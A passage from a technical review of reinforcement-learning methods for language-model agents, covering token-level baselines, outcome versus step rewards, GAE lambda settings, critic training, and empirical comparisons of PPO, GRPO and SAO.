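An attempt with twice the gradient therefore adds four times as much to the first term. The constant baseline that minimizes the variance is an average reward weighted by the squared length of S, which Li and colleagues call the attempt's energy:

$$B^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big]}$$

Suppose one of four attempts at the coding task passes, and one failure has four times the energy of each of the other attempts. The baseline falls from 0.25 to 1/7, or about 0.14, and the high-energy failure gets a weight of −0.14 instead of −0.25. If the pass has the high energy instead, the baseline rises to 0.57 and the pass gets a weight of +0.43 instead of +0.75. In both cases, the attempt with the largest gradient has less influence on the update.

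This formula is decades old. Li and colleagues replace the total energy with the energy accumulated up to each token, so the baseline changes along the attempt. For a group of N attempts with one final reward, it is

$$\hat B_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\hat W_{i,t}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat W_{i,t}}, \qquad \hat W_{i,t} = \sum_{j\le t}\hat w_{i,j}$$

Computing each token's true gradient would take a separate backward pass. The cheap substitute ŵ uses only the probabilities that the model has already computed:

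$$\hat w = 1 - 2\pi(a) + \sum_{v}\pi(v)^2$$

Here π(a) is the probability of the sampled token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, ŵ is 0.5 for either. If it gives one token 99% and another 1%, ŵ is 0.0002 for the likely token and 1.96 for the unlikely one. Unlikely tokens therefore contribute most of the energy. Li and colleagues show that ŵ is approximately proportional to the squared gradient of the model's last layer, and they assume the same is true of the other layers.

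Calling the method "optimal" depends on further assumptions. The exact solution includes the overlap between gradients at different tokens, which takes too much computation to calculate. Li and colleagues assume that gradients within an attempt point in similar directions, and that attempts at the same prompt have about the same energy remaining. The group estimate also includes each attempt's own reward, which biases the gradient. With a plain group mean, this bias changes only the gradient's size, but here it can also change the direction because the energy weights depend on the sampled tokens. The effect should be largest in small groups.

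The method also does not identify good steps. Every attempt in the group has the same baseline at a given token position, so a wrong edit in a passing attempt still gets a positive weight.

Li and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, using one model that answered directly and another that could run Python code for up to five turns. The table shows each method's best score during training, in percent, on two years of the AIME competition. OGB is the energy-weighted baseline without the token-level change, and SimpleTIR discards attempts with invalid turns.

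| Method | AIME 2024, no tools | AIME 2025, no tools | AIME 2024, with Python | AIME 2025, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.4 | 25.3 | 27.6 | 18.5 |
| RLOO | 29.0 | 24.4 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| OGB | 33.1 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 21.2 |
| SimpleTIR | not tested | not tested | 37.9 | 26.7 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 37.3 | 30.3 | 41.5 | 28.1 |

The more practical result is that groups of 4 performed about as well as groups of 32, which cut total tokens by 66% without tools and 68% with them. This saving would matter a great deal for agents whose attempts take an hour. But the longest tests allowed 10 turns and 16,000 tokens, so it is unclear whether the saving would hold in a sixty-turn coding task.

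Attempt length was a poor substitute for energy. Attempts of the same length had very different energies, and within a group, longer attempts sometimes had less energy than shorter ones. Weighting by length made training collapse early.

### Whether noise causes training collapse

In the runs by Li and colleagues, most of the competing methods collapsed within about 100 steps, as the gradient surged and scores dropped. SimpleTIR lasted longer but also collapsed, while the Optimal Token Baseline stayed stable. Li and colleagues conclude that gradient noise is a main cause of collapse.

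Another possible cause is the numerical mismatch between the probabilities that the generation and training software compute. The experiments are well suited to studying this mismatch because their use of dense models and one update per batch rules out contributions from changing expert choices and stale data.

Li and colleagues added two standard corrections for the mismatch to GRPO. One caps the probability ratios, and the other masks out tokens with extreme ratios. Both made training without tools more stable, which suggests that the mismatch was part of the problem there. Neither was enough to stabilize training when the model used Python. Training with the new baseline was stable in both settings. The baseline also kept the two sets of probabilities closer together, although it doesn't correct the difference directly.

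Noisy updates may push the model into states where the two programs disagree more, and the disagreement may then bias later updates. But a model that is already collapsing could also produce both large gradients and a large mismatch. A more decisive test would be to run GRPO with identical probabilities in both programs. If training still collapsed, the mismatch could not be the cause.

The variance measurements are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they use the same substitute ŵ as the method's baseline. The steadier gradient norms do not have this problem.

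The Qwen team's uncorrected runs collapsed, which shows that mismatch matters in some models. Noise is probably one of several causes, and Li and colleagues argue convincingly that correcting the mismatch is not always enough.

### Is outcome feedback inherently harder to learn from?

The variance bound applies to one way of using outcome rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions a better method could learn almost as much from outcome rewards as from feedback on every step.

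Their method takes a fixed set of attempts with total rewards and fits a reward for each step, choosing the step rewards so that their sums match the observed totals. An algorithm designed for step feedback can then use the result. For a new policy π, the error in its estimated total reward is at most on the order of

$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of attempts, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C_sa measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the policy that collected the data did.

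It is surprising that this works, because errors in the step rewards could cancel. A fitted function might give an early edit 0.3 too much and a later test run 0.3 too little, and still get every total right. But if attempts reach the same state by different routes and leave it in different ways, an error before that state cannot cancel out in every continuation. Some combinations will then have the wrong total, and fitting will correct the errors.

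The result therefore depends on attempts passing through shared states. Without them, coverage has to hold for whole trajectories, a much stricter condition. For example, if a new policy makes each of 62 choices 10% more likely, the whole trajectory becomes about 370 times as likely. Any single state-action pair along it becomes only 1.1 times as likely, provided the choices don't affect which states come later.

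Language models lose this benefit when the state is the full context, because attempts never share a context again once they diverge. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions then essentially becomes coverage of trajectories. Two coding attempts can still produce the same repository contents in different ways, but a method benefits only if it recognizes that the situations are equivalent.

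The theorem also requires that the true reward function be among the candidates and that the data come from one fixed policy, whereas an agent's policy keeps changing during training. "No harder" also allows for polynomial factors in length. The number of attempts in the bound grows with T³, which is about 238,000 for 62 turns. This is an upper limit, so the number actually needed may be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will be small.

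In the theorem, step feedback reveals the true reward at each step. If a coding task's only true reward comes from the final tests, that feedback would be zero until the end and would add nothing. But developers usually want to know whether a step improved the chance of passing, which its advantage measures.

Jia and colleagues show that using the advantages of any fixed policy as step rewards doesn't change which policy is best. For any new policy, these advantages add up on average to its improvement over the fixed one. Using the expected final reward after each step instead can make a worse policy look best. In their counterexample, that policy's expected reward is below the best policy's by at least a third of the maximum reward.

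*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that collect new data as they learn. If a suitable form of coverage holds, outcome rewards need at most about T times as many attempts as step rewards in the bounds the paper compares. But outcome rewards may not be enough even when the trajectory is short. The paper constructs a two-step problem in which the agent knows how its actions change the state. With step rewards, the number of attempts needed grows with the square of the number of reward parameters, while with outcome rewards alone it grows exponentially.

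Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap between the two kinds of feedback probably comes from the algorithms. This is plausible for current agent training, but they do not test it. The online algorithm of Chen and colleagues keeps all its past attempts, fits rewards and values to them jointly, and explores where its estimates are optimistic. They describe the underlying optimization as computationally inefficient, even without a large language model. GRPO, by contrast, discards each batch after one or a few updates, so any information those updates miss in a sixty-turn attempt is lost.

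## How far below one can lambda go before critic errors do harm?

Lowering λ reduces noise, but it also reduces how much of the final reward reaches the early tokens. At λ = 0.95, the reward's weight in a token's advantage halves for about every 14 tokens between that token and the reward.

| λ | Reward's weight 1,000 tokens before the end | Reward's weight 16,200 tokens before the end |
|---|---|---|
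| 0.95 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 10⁻³⁶¹ |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁷¹ |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rest comes from the critic's later predictions, which are on average about 1/(1 − λ) tokens ahead, or 20 tokens at λ = 0.95. An early token's advantage is then roughly the change in the critic's prediction over the next line or two of text, and whether the attempt passed barely affects it.

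The harm depends on how long the critic's mistakes last. Suppose the critic again overrates the state after the wrong edit by 0.3, and its predictions stay too high until the agent runs a test n tokens later. The mistake then adds 0.3(1 − λⁿ) to the edit's average advantage. With n = 1,000:

| λ | Average advantage of the wrong edit | Gap to the right edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.99 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
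| 0.999 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.9999 | −0.17 | 0.37 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

If the agent ran the test after 20 tokens instead, λ = 0.999 would add only 0.006. A value of λ is therefore safe when 1/(1 − λ) is much larger than the number of tokens over which the critic stays wrong.

For agents, the effect of λ also depends on which tokens GAE counts. At λ = 0.9999, the first token receives 20% of the reward if GAE counts 16,200 model-written tokens, but almost none if it counts a full context of 131,000. SAO, a method that trains agents from one attempt per task, skips tool outputs when it computes GAE (*Li²SAO*, 2026).

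### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied a case where critic errors ruined training in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer). They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They first used PPO with two common choices, λ = 0.95 and a critic initialized from a reward model. The model's answers soon became much shorter, and its accuracy fell.

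The program that checked the answers did not take length into account, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages and found that earlier tokens had higher ones. A reward model is trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished text a lower score. A critic initialized from one therefore predicts more reward as an answer proceeds, even if the reasoning is bad. These rising predictions make the TD errors positive, and Yuan and colleagues argue that the errors add up to the largest bias at the earliest tokens, which favors short answers. The critic may also favor short answers more directly, because at λ = 0.95 any token that makes the text look closer to finished raises the next predictions and earns a positive advantage.

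Their first remedy was to train the critic before the policy, by sampling answers from a fixed policy and training the critic to predict the observed rewards. The critic's loss fell quickly and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic first learned the right range of values and then which tokens help. The slower phase seems to matter, since accuracy on the AIME competition after 100 steps of policy training rose from 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining to 30.1% with 100. It fell to 25.1% with 150 steps, which they attribute to overfitting.

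The other remedy was to use different λ values for the critic and the policy. At λ = 0.95, the final reward did little to correct the critic's predictions for early tokens. Yuan and colleagues set the critic's λ to 1, as Schulman and colleagues had done for robots, and tried four values for the policy. The table shows accuracy on AIME, GPQA science questions and Codeforces programming problems.

| λ for the policy | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
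|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% | 48.1% | 11.7% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% | 48.7% | 12.8% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% | 48.3% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 46.9% | 8.4% |

The policy did worst with λ = 1 on all three tests. This result is among the strongest evidence against setting λ to exactly 1, although Yuan and colleagues report only one score per setting. They also recommend a lower λ because it speeds up learning on a limited budget, so the run at λ = 1 might have caught up with more training.

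The result at a lambda of 0.9 is surprising because nearly all the policy's training signal came through the critic. A token 100 places before the end keeps only 0.003% of the reward at that setting. The critic had learned from real outcomes, and its predictions were evidently good enough for the policy to learn a great deal from them.

Bootstrapping can still add bias, because the critic's later predictions replace part of the reward and depend on which token the model chose. Yuan and colleagues argue that a policy can use any critic at any λ without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the prediction subtracted at the current token and leaves the later ones in the formula.

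### Scaling lambda with length

A fixed λ treats short and long attempts very differently. Six weeks later, many of the same researchers proposed a λ that depends on length. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, require the GAE coefficients to add up to a fixed multiple α of the attempt's length L:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\lambda^t = \frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha L \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

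The first token's weight on the observed reward is then almost the same at every length:

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}\right)^{L} \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

Later tokens keep more. Wei and colleagues show that a token with a fraction f of the attempt still to come keeps about e^(−f/α).

| α | First token's weight on the reward | λ for 1,000 tokens | λ for 16,200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.9993 | 0.99996 |
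| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.998 | 0.99988 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.9975 | 0.99985 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.99 | 0.9994 |
| 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.98 | 0.9988 |

VAPO uses α = 0.05, so the outcome reward still contributes almost nothing directly to the advantages of early tokens. The reward gets at least half the weight only for tokens in the last 3.5% of an answer. The rule mainly makes GAE use critic predictions from further ahead. In a 10,000-token answer, the average distance from a token to those predictions grows from 20 tokens at λ = 0.95 to 500.

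The full method averaged 60% on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter model. Removing the length rule lowered the score to 45%, removing the separate settings for critic and policy lowered it to 33%, and removing critic pretraining lowered it to 11%. Without pretraining, the answers collapsed as they did in plain PPO, which scored 5%. Each test removed only one of seven changes, so the losses can overlap. The researchers did not test λ = 1 for the policy.

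Making λ depend on an attempt's final length can make the average advantage wrong even with an exact critic, whereas a fixed λ would leave it correct. With α = 0.4, a TD error 5,000 tokens later keeps 29% of its weight in a 10,000-token attempt and 54% in a 20,000-token attempt. If failures run longer than successes, the advantages of early tokens therefore give more weight to later TD errors from failures than to those from successes. None of these experiments measures the size of this effect.

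### How much bootstrapping a better critic allows

Qi and colleagues developed Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO) by changing one part of the training method at a time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly 100% reward on such a small set, so a lower reward suggests a fault in the training method rather than in the model or the problems. Each run lasted 1,500 iterations of 1,024 attempts, and they used AIME 2025 as a held-out test.

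Qi and colleagues began with PPO and λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. The reward rose at first and then collapsed, so λ = 1 does not guarantee stability. PPO clips probability ratios, usually at 20%, which stops a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% but allows one from 50% to 59%. They first replaced this clipping with a limit on the absolute change in probability, a method called DPPO. Training was then stable at λ = 1 but became unstable again at 0.99, which they kept as a stress test for the next changes.

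The next change was to bound the critic's predictions. With a reward of 0 or 1, no state can have a value above 1 or below 0, but the usual critic can output any number, and theirs went outside the range. Qi and colleagues passed its raw output z through a function that cannot:

$$V = 0.5 + \frac{\arctan z}{\pi}$$

With this bound, the training reward approached 1 even at λ = 0.99. A critic prediction of 3 would only be a noisy baseline at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.99 it would also raise the advantages of the tokens that led up to it.

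Qi and colleagues then trained the critic on observed rewards, as Yuan and colleagues had done, and kept λ = 0.99 for the policy. Training became faster and more stable. The comparison also exposed a problem with explained variance, a common measure of a critic's quality:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target}-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target})}$$

An explained variance of one normally means that the critic predicts its target perfectly. With bootstrapped targets, it quickly approached one while the policy's training was still unstable.

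A bootstrapped target contains the critic's own earlier predictions, so a critic can match its targets closely and still be wrong about the rewards. Suppose a critic predicts 0.9 for attempts that open with a plan and 0.1 for the rest. The two kinds are equally common, and both pass half the time. At λ = 0.99, the reward has a weight of only 0.004% in the target 1,000 tokens before the end, and the critic's predictions at nearby tokens make up the rest. The targets are therefore close to 0.9 and 0.1, and explained variance is close to one. Measured against the actual rewards, explained variance is 1 − 0.41/0.25 = −0.64, which is worse than predicting 0.5 for every attempt. The policy then learns to open with a plan, which doesn't help it pass.

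An accurate critic can still score low against observed rewards. In the coding task, an exact critic explains only 12% of the variance in rewards after the agent's first choice and 23% after the edit, because the rest depends on what happens later.

Many PPO implementations also normalize the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Qi and colleagues object that advantages should shrink toward zero as the policy approaches perfection. If nearly every attempt passes and the remaining advantages are around ±0.01, mostly from critic error, normalization scales them up to about ±1. Subtracting the mean can also make a small positive advantage negative. Removing normalization left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on the held-out problems.

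Finally, they compared three settings of λ for the policy. A fixed 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but held-out accuracy peaked early and then declined. With λ = 1, held-out accuracy did not decline, but learning was slower. With the length rule at α = 0.4, the policy learned faster than with λ = 1 and overfitted less than with 0.99, so Qi and colleagues judged this setting the best compromise.

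The bound also helped in a larger test with 40,300 mathematics problems and answers of up to 24,000 tokens. Removing it slowed learning and lowered held-out accuracy, while restoring normalization did only modest harm. In tests on two 30-billion-parameter models, Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with a critic that had observed-reward targets, the length rule and normalized advantages, but no bound. On one of the models, that critic's held-out accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 steps, so observed-reward targets and an adaptive λ were not enough by themselves.

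The studies disagree about critic pretraining. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from a warm-up on their small set, though they used one in the larger tests. Yuan and colleagues may have needed pretraining mainly to undo the bias from the reward model. But *Li²SAO* reports that large-scale critic pretraining also proved essential in SAO, and treats GAE errors from an untrained critic as the main problem to solve.

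### Settings just below one

Many comparisons test lambda only at 0.95 and 1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model that made GRPO popular, includes one such comparison on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at 0.95 and nearly as well at 1. The report describes PPO as highly sensitive to lambda.

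Venkatraman and colleagues warn that such coarse comparisons can miss a narrow but useful range of λ. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, and compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888. They chose the lower value so that the first of 8,192 tokens would keep 40% of the reward, but they limited responses to 6,144 tokens, so the first token kept at least 50%. The lower value gave clearly higher rewards, both with an ordinary critic and with one that could see the correct answer. Each curve averages only two runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

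In Wei and colleagues' control tasks, by contrast, removing the last of the bootstrapping made almost no difference. PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. These tasks had at most 200 steps. Training made one policy update of fixed size per batch, so a change in the size of the gradient could not speed up or slow down learning.

Wei and colleagues also compared different amounts of bootstrapping in training language models. One set of runs trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The other trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to do command-line tasks in up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens of context. The table gives average test scores in percent.

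| Task and attempts per update | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Command line, 128 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Command line, 512 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Command line, 2,048 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

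Heavy bootstrapping (α = 0.1) did about as well as the lighter settings with small batches, but fell more than a point behind with 1,024 or more attempts per update. Critic error would explain this, because larger batches reduce noise but not the critic's error. Measurements in HalfCheetah also support this explanation. As training went on, the direction of the average gradient moved further from that of the true gradient under heavy bootstrapping than under lighter bootstrapping.

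Neither α = 0.5 nor α = 1.5 was consistently better for the command-line agents. Each score comes from a single training run, so differences of one or two points mean little. These results are the most relevant to long agent attempts, but they include neither λ = 1 nor a λ low enough to show where critic errors start to do harm.

### For and against exactly one

The main argument for λ = 1 is that critic errors then add noise but no bias. A developer also doesn't need to know how long those errors last. Hu and colleagues found training more stable at λ = 1 than at 0.95. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes a second project, Logic-RL, that succeeded with PPO at γ = 1 and λ = 1.

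Testing λ = 0.95 against λ = 1 on long answers mostly compares the critic's estimates with the observed reward. If 0.95 loses, the critic was not good enough to replace the reward, but 0.9999 might still have won. Yuan and colleagues found that 0.95 beat 1 when they used a pretrained critic that learned from observed rewards. Results may differ partly because some experiments lower λ for the critic and the policy together, which makes the critic worse just as the policy starts to rely on it more.

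The evidence for setting λ to 1 is stronger for the critic than for the policy. VAPO lost 27 points without separate settings, and Qi and colleagues saw better training after switching to observed rewards. For the policy, Yuan and colleagues, Venkatraman and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues all found that a value below one gave some advantage in final scores or speed. All three made these comparisons on single answers to mathematics problems or puzzles. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) has no critic and uses λ to spread group advantages over earlier tokens, so the gains it reports at 0.98 and 0.99 are not evidence on this question.

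An exact λ of 1 is therefore a sensible starting point when the critic is new or unreliable, though it may make learning somewhat slow when the critic is good. λ can go only slightly below 1 before early tokens receive very little of the observed reward. In an attempt with 16,200 model-written tokens, the first token receives about half of that reward at λ = 0.99996 and less than a millionth at λ = 0.999.

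## When is a learned critic worth its cost?

A critic for a language model is usually another copy of the model, with an output layer that returns one number instead of a probability for each token. It takes extra memory and computation, and developers have to keep it accurate as the policy changes. A group baseline needs no extra model, but it needs several attempts at every task. A critic is therefore most likely to be worth using when each attempt takes a lot of time or computation and each update uses few attempts. Experiments from 2026 mostly support this, although some of the most relevant evidence comes from single training runs.

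### PPO and GRPO with the same objective

Earlier comparisons of PPO and GRPO typically used one batch size and a narrow set of tasks. In November 2026, Wei and colleagues varied batch size and tasks across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods started from the same policy and used the same number of attempts per update.

They also shared an objective, which multiplies each token's advantage by its probability ratio and gives no gradient to tokens whose ratio falls below 0.5 or above 5. They differed only in how they computed the advantages. GRPO compared up to 16 attempts at the same task, while PPO made one attempt per task and used a pretrained critic. The parameter α again sets how much PPO bootstraps, from heavily at 0.1 to lightly at 1.5.

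The table compares GRPO with the best PPO setting at each batch size. It shows average test scores, in percent, for a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter agent on command-line tasks.

| Task and attempts per update | GRPO | Best PPO setting | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 2.7 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 1.0 |
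| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | −0.2 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 0.1 |
| Command line, 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 4.7 |
| Command line, 512 | 32.9 | 38.8 | 5.9 |
| Command line, 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 0.2 |

Choosing the best PPO setting after seeing the results slightly favors PPO. But on command-line tasks, both PPO settings beat GRPO at 128 and 512 attempts, and all three tied at 2,048. PPO's 5.9-point lead is large given that the agent scored 18.0% before training. In mathematics, at 1,024 attempts, GRPO beat heavily bootstrapped PPO by two points and tied the PPO settings that bootstrapped less.

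In the simulated control task Pendulum, GRPO needed larger batches to beat heavily bootstrapped PPO as attempts got longer. With 5-step attempts, GRPO already led at the smallest batch size, 4 attempts per update. It needed 256 attempts per update at 25 steps and 65,536 at 200 steps. In HalfCheetah, another simulated control task, lightly bootstrapped PPO still led with 200-step attempts at the largest batch size tested, 65,536. Across both tasks, GRPO led or tied PPO in 15 of 18 comparisons at the largest batch sizes.

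### Why larger batches favor a group baseline

Wei and colleagues explain this pattern through the direction of the gradient, because common optimizers largely ignore its length. An estimator's alignment, c, is the cosine between its average gradient and the true gradient. For a batch of B attempts with noise scale ν, the expected cosine given earlier for unbiased estimates is multiplied by c:

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

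Larger batches shrink the noise term, but the cosine can never rise above c. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers c, while a good critic also lowers ν. If PPO has both the lower alignment and the lower noise scale, and it leads at small batches, GRPO overtakes it at

$$B^* = \frac{k\,\nu_G - \nu_P}{1 - k}$$

In this formula, ν_P and ν_G are the noise scales of PPO and GRPO, and k is the squared ratio of PPO's alignment to GRPO's.

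The following values are invented to show the effect:

| Estimator | c | ν | Cosine at 128 attempts | Cosine at 2,048 | Cosine at 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, heavy bootstrapping | 0.80 | 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Critic, light bootstrapping | 0.98 | 2,000 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Group baseline | 1.00 | 4,000 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Here the group baseline overtakes heavy bootstrapping at about 4,300 attempts per update and light bootstrapping at about 46,500. Well below 46,500, the group baseline and light bootstrapping are so close that their training scores would probably look tied.

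To test the formula, Wei and colleagues estimated c and ν in the control tasks from batches of 65,536 attempts, then predicted the cosine at smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. After the first 500 updates in HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, but it had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the formula predicts a higher cosine for GRPO at every batch size, so it does not explain all of PPO's success.

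The formula also describes only a single update from a fixed policy. Over many updates, PPO and GRPO change the policy in different ways, and a small early difference can grow or disappear. Wei and colleagues tested this explanation only in the control tasks, so for language models it remains a plausible but untested account of the scores.

### GPU-hours and extra attempts

Batch size largely determines how much computation a run uses, because every command-line run made 200 updates. PPO with 128 attempts per update scored 33.8% using an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 attempts per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. But at 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched both PPO settings with 18% to 29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 attempts per update had the highest average score, and every run with a larger batch used more computation.

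These estimates leave out the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the command-line agents. All the PPO runs shared that pretraining. If a developer needed the critic for only one run, PPO would take about 141 GPU-hours, including pretraining, which is less than half of GRPO's 342. The estimates also omit the processors that run the agent's commands. Including them would favor PPO further, since GRPO made four times as many attempts.

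PPO looks less favorable when the comparison counts attempts. Pretraining the critic for command-line tasks used 16,000 attempts, while the PPO run with 128 attempts per update used 25,600. In mathematics, pretraining the critic used 3,200 attempts, as many as the entire GRPO run at the smallest batch size. Some of PPO's lead at small batch sizes may come from this extra data.

The command-line results have other limits. Each setting had only one training run, and the reported standard errors come from repeating the evaluation, so they do not cover variation between training runs. PPO led in all four comparisons at the smaller batches, so it is credible that PPO does better there, but how much better is uncertain. The critic also had access to the grading tests and the system's target state, which the agent could not see. GRPO used groups of 16 attempts per task, so a batch of 128 attempts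 covered only 8 tasks, while PPO's covered 128. Wei and colleagues checked the choice of group size in mathematics and control, but not for these command-line agents.

The experiments used one starting model for each kind of language task and did not vary the size of the critic. The agents averaged only 26 to 30 turns. If the crossover keeps moving to larger batches as attempts get longer, a critic might help a sixty-turn agent at batch sizes where it did not help these agents.

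### Waiting for the slowest attempt

A group baseline also causes delays, which a count of attempts doesn't include. In synchronous training, the model generates a full batch before each update, so many GPUs sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes. Asynchronous training avoids this by generating attempts and updating the model at the same time. But with a group baseline, a finished attempt still can't be used for an update until the other attempts at the same task finish.

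If seven of eight attempts at a bug take ten minutes and the last one takes an hour, GRPO cannot compute any of their advantages until the hour is up. Meanwhile, training on attempts at other tasks changes the policy, so the seven early attempts are out of date by the time they are used. A critic can score each attempt as soon as it finishes.

Hou, Li and colleagues (July 2026) proposed SAO in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. SAO makes one attempt per task and relies on a critic. The policy may be updated several times during a long attempt, and keeping every old version to recompute probabilities would be impractical, so SAO stores each token's probability when the model generates it. It then drops every token for which the ratio between the current and stored probabilities falls outside a fixed range, whether the token's advantage is positive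 or negative. The range was 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and 0.2 to 4 for coding.

Without a group, errors in the critic directly make the policy's updates noisier. Hou and colleagues therefore pretrained the critic on a large scale and, during training, updated it twice for every policy update so it could keep up. They froze its attention layers, where most of its gradient instability arose, and trained the rest. The critic learned from observed rewards, while the policy used the length rule with α = 1.5.

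The SAO experiments used a 30-billion-parameter model. SAO trained on 128 attempts per update, and GRPO used the same number, divided into 16 groups of 8. The model could run Python in the mathematics tests.

| Test | GRPO, usual clipping | GRPO, SAO's clipping | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.2% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 54.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
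| IMOAnswerBench | 55.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | not reported | 27.0% | 29.8% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO came from the clipping. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and the table gives its scores from before the collapse. When GRPO used the same clipping, SAO led it by about four points on each mathematics test and by 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The coding lead is 14 bugs, and sampling error alone is about two points on each score. The mathematics results are more convincing because SAO led on all four tests, but Hou and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

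The two methods performed about equally until roughly step 400, so a shorter experiment would not have shown the difference. The batch size of 128 is also in the range where Wei and colleagues found that a critic helped their command-line agents.

Hou and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
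| Critic trained with all its layers | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| VAPO, without SAO's clipping | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Average of recent rewards in place of the critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

The last row is the best evidence that single attempts need a critic. That version used the average of the eight most recent rewards for the same problem as its baseline, and it ended close to the model's scores before reinforcement learning, 80.4% and 53.3%. However, those rewards came from earlier policies, so they are a poorer baseline than rewards from a fresh group of attempts would be. The effect of freezing the attention layers is less clear, since it added nearly seven points on AIME but almost nothing on BeyondAIME.

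A critic is also useful when the agent cannot repeat a task. Hou and colleagues simulated a writing assistant that got one reward per request, and they changed the preferred style during training. With SAO, rewards recovered faster after each change than with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards. GRPO cannot work here because each request has only one response.

### SAO without a pretrained critic

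SAO's pretrained critic and the process that produced it are not public, so in October 2026 *Li²SAO* tested the method with a critic that started as a copy of the policy and trained for only ten steps before the policy began to change. The experiments trained 4-billion-parameter models on mathematics for 500 steps, either with text alone or with up to 16 turns of Python. The table gives average accuracy over three years of AIME.

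| Method | Text only, step 100 | Text only, step 500 | Python, step 100 | Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| SAO without pretraining | 25.2% | 61.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Groups first, then SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 64.6% |

SAO without pretraining started far behind GRPO on both tasks. It stayed behind with text alone but finished ahead with Python. Its critic was at first worse than a constant prediction, with an explained variance of about −3 on text and −5 on Python. It matched a constant prediction at about step 30 on text and a few steps later on Python.

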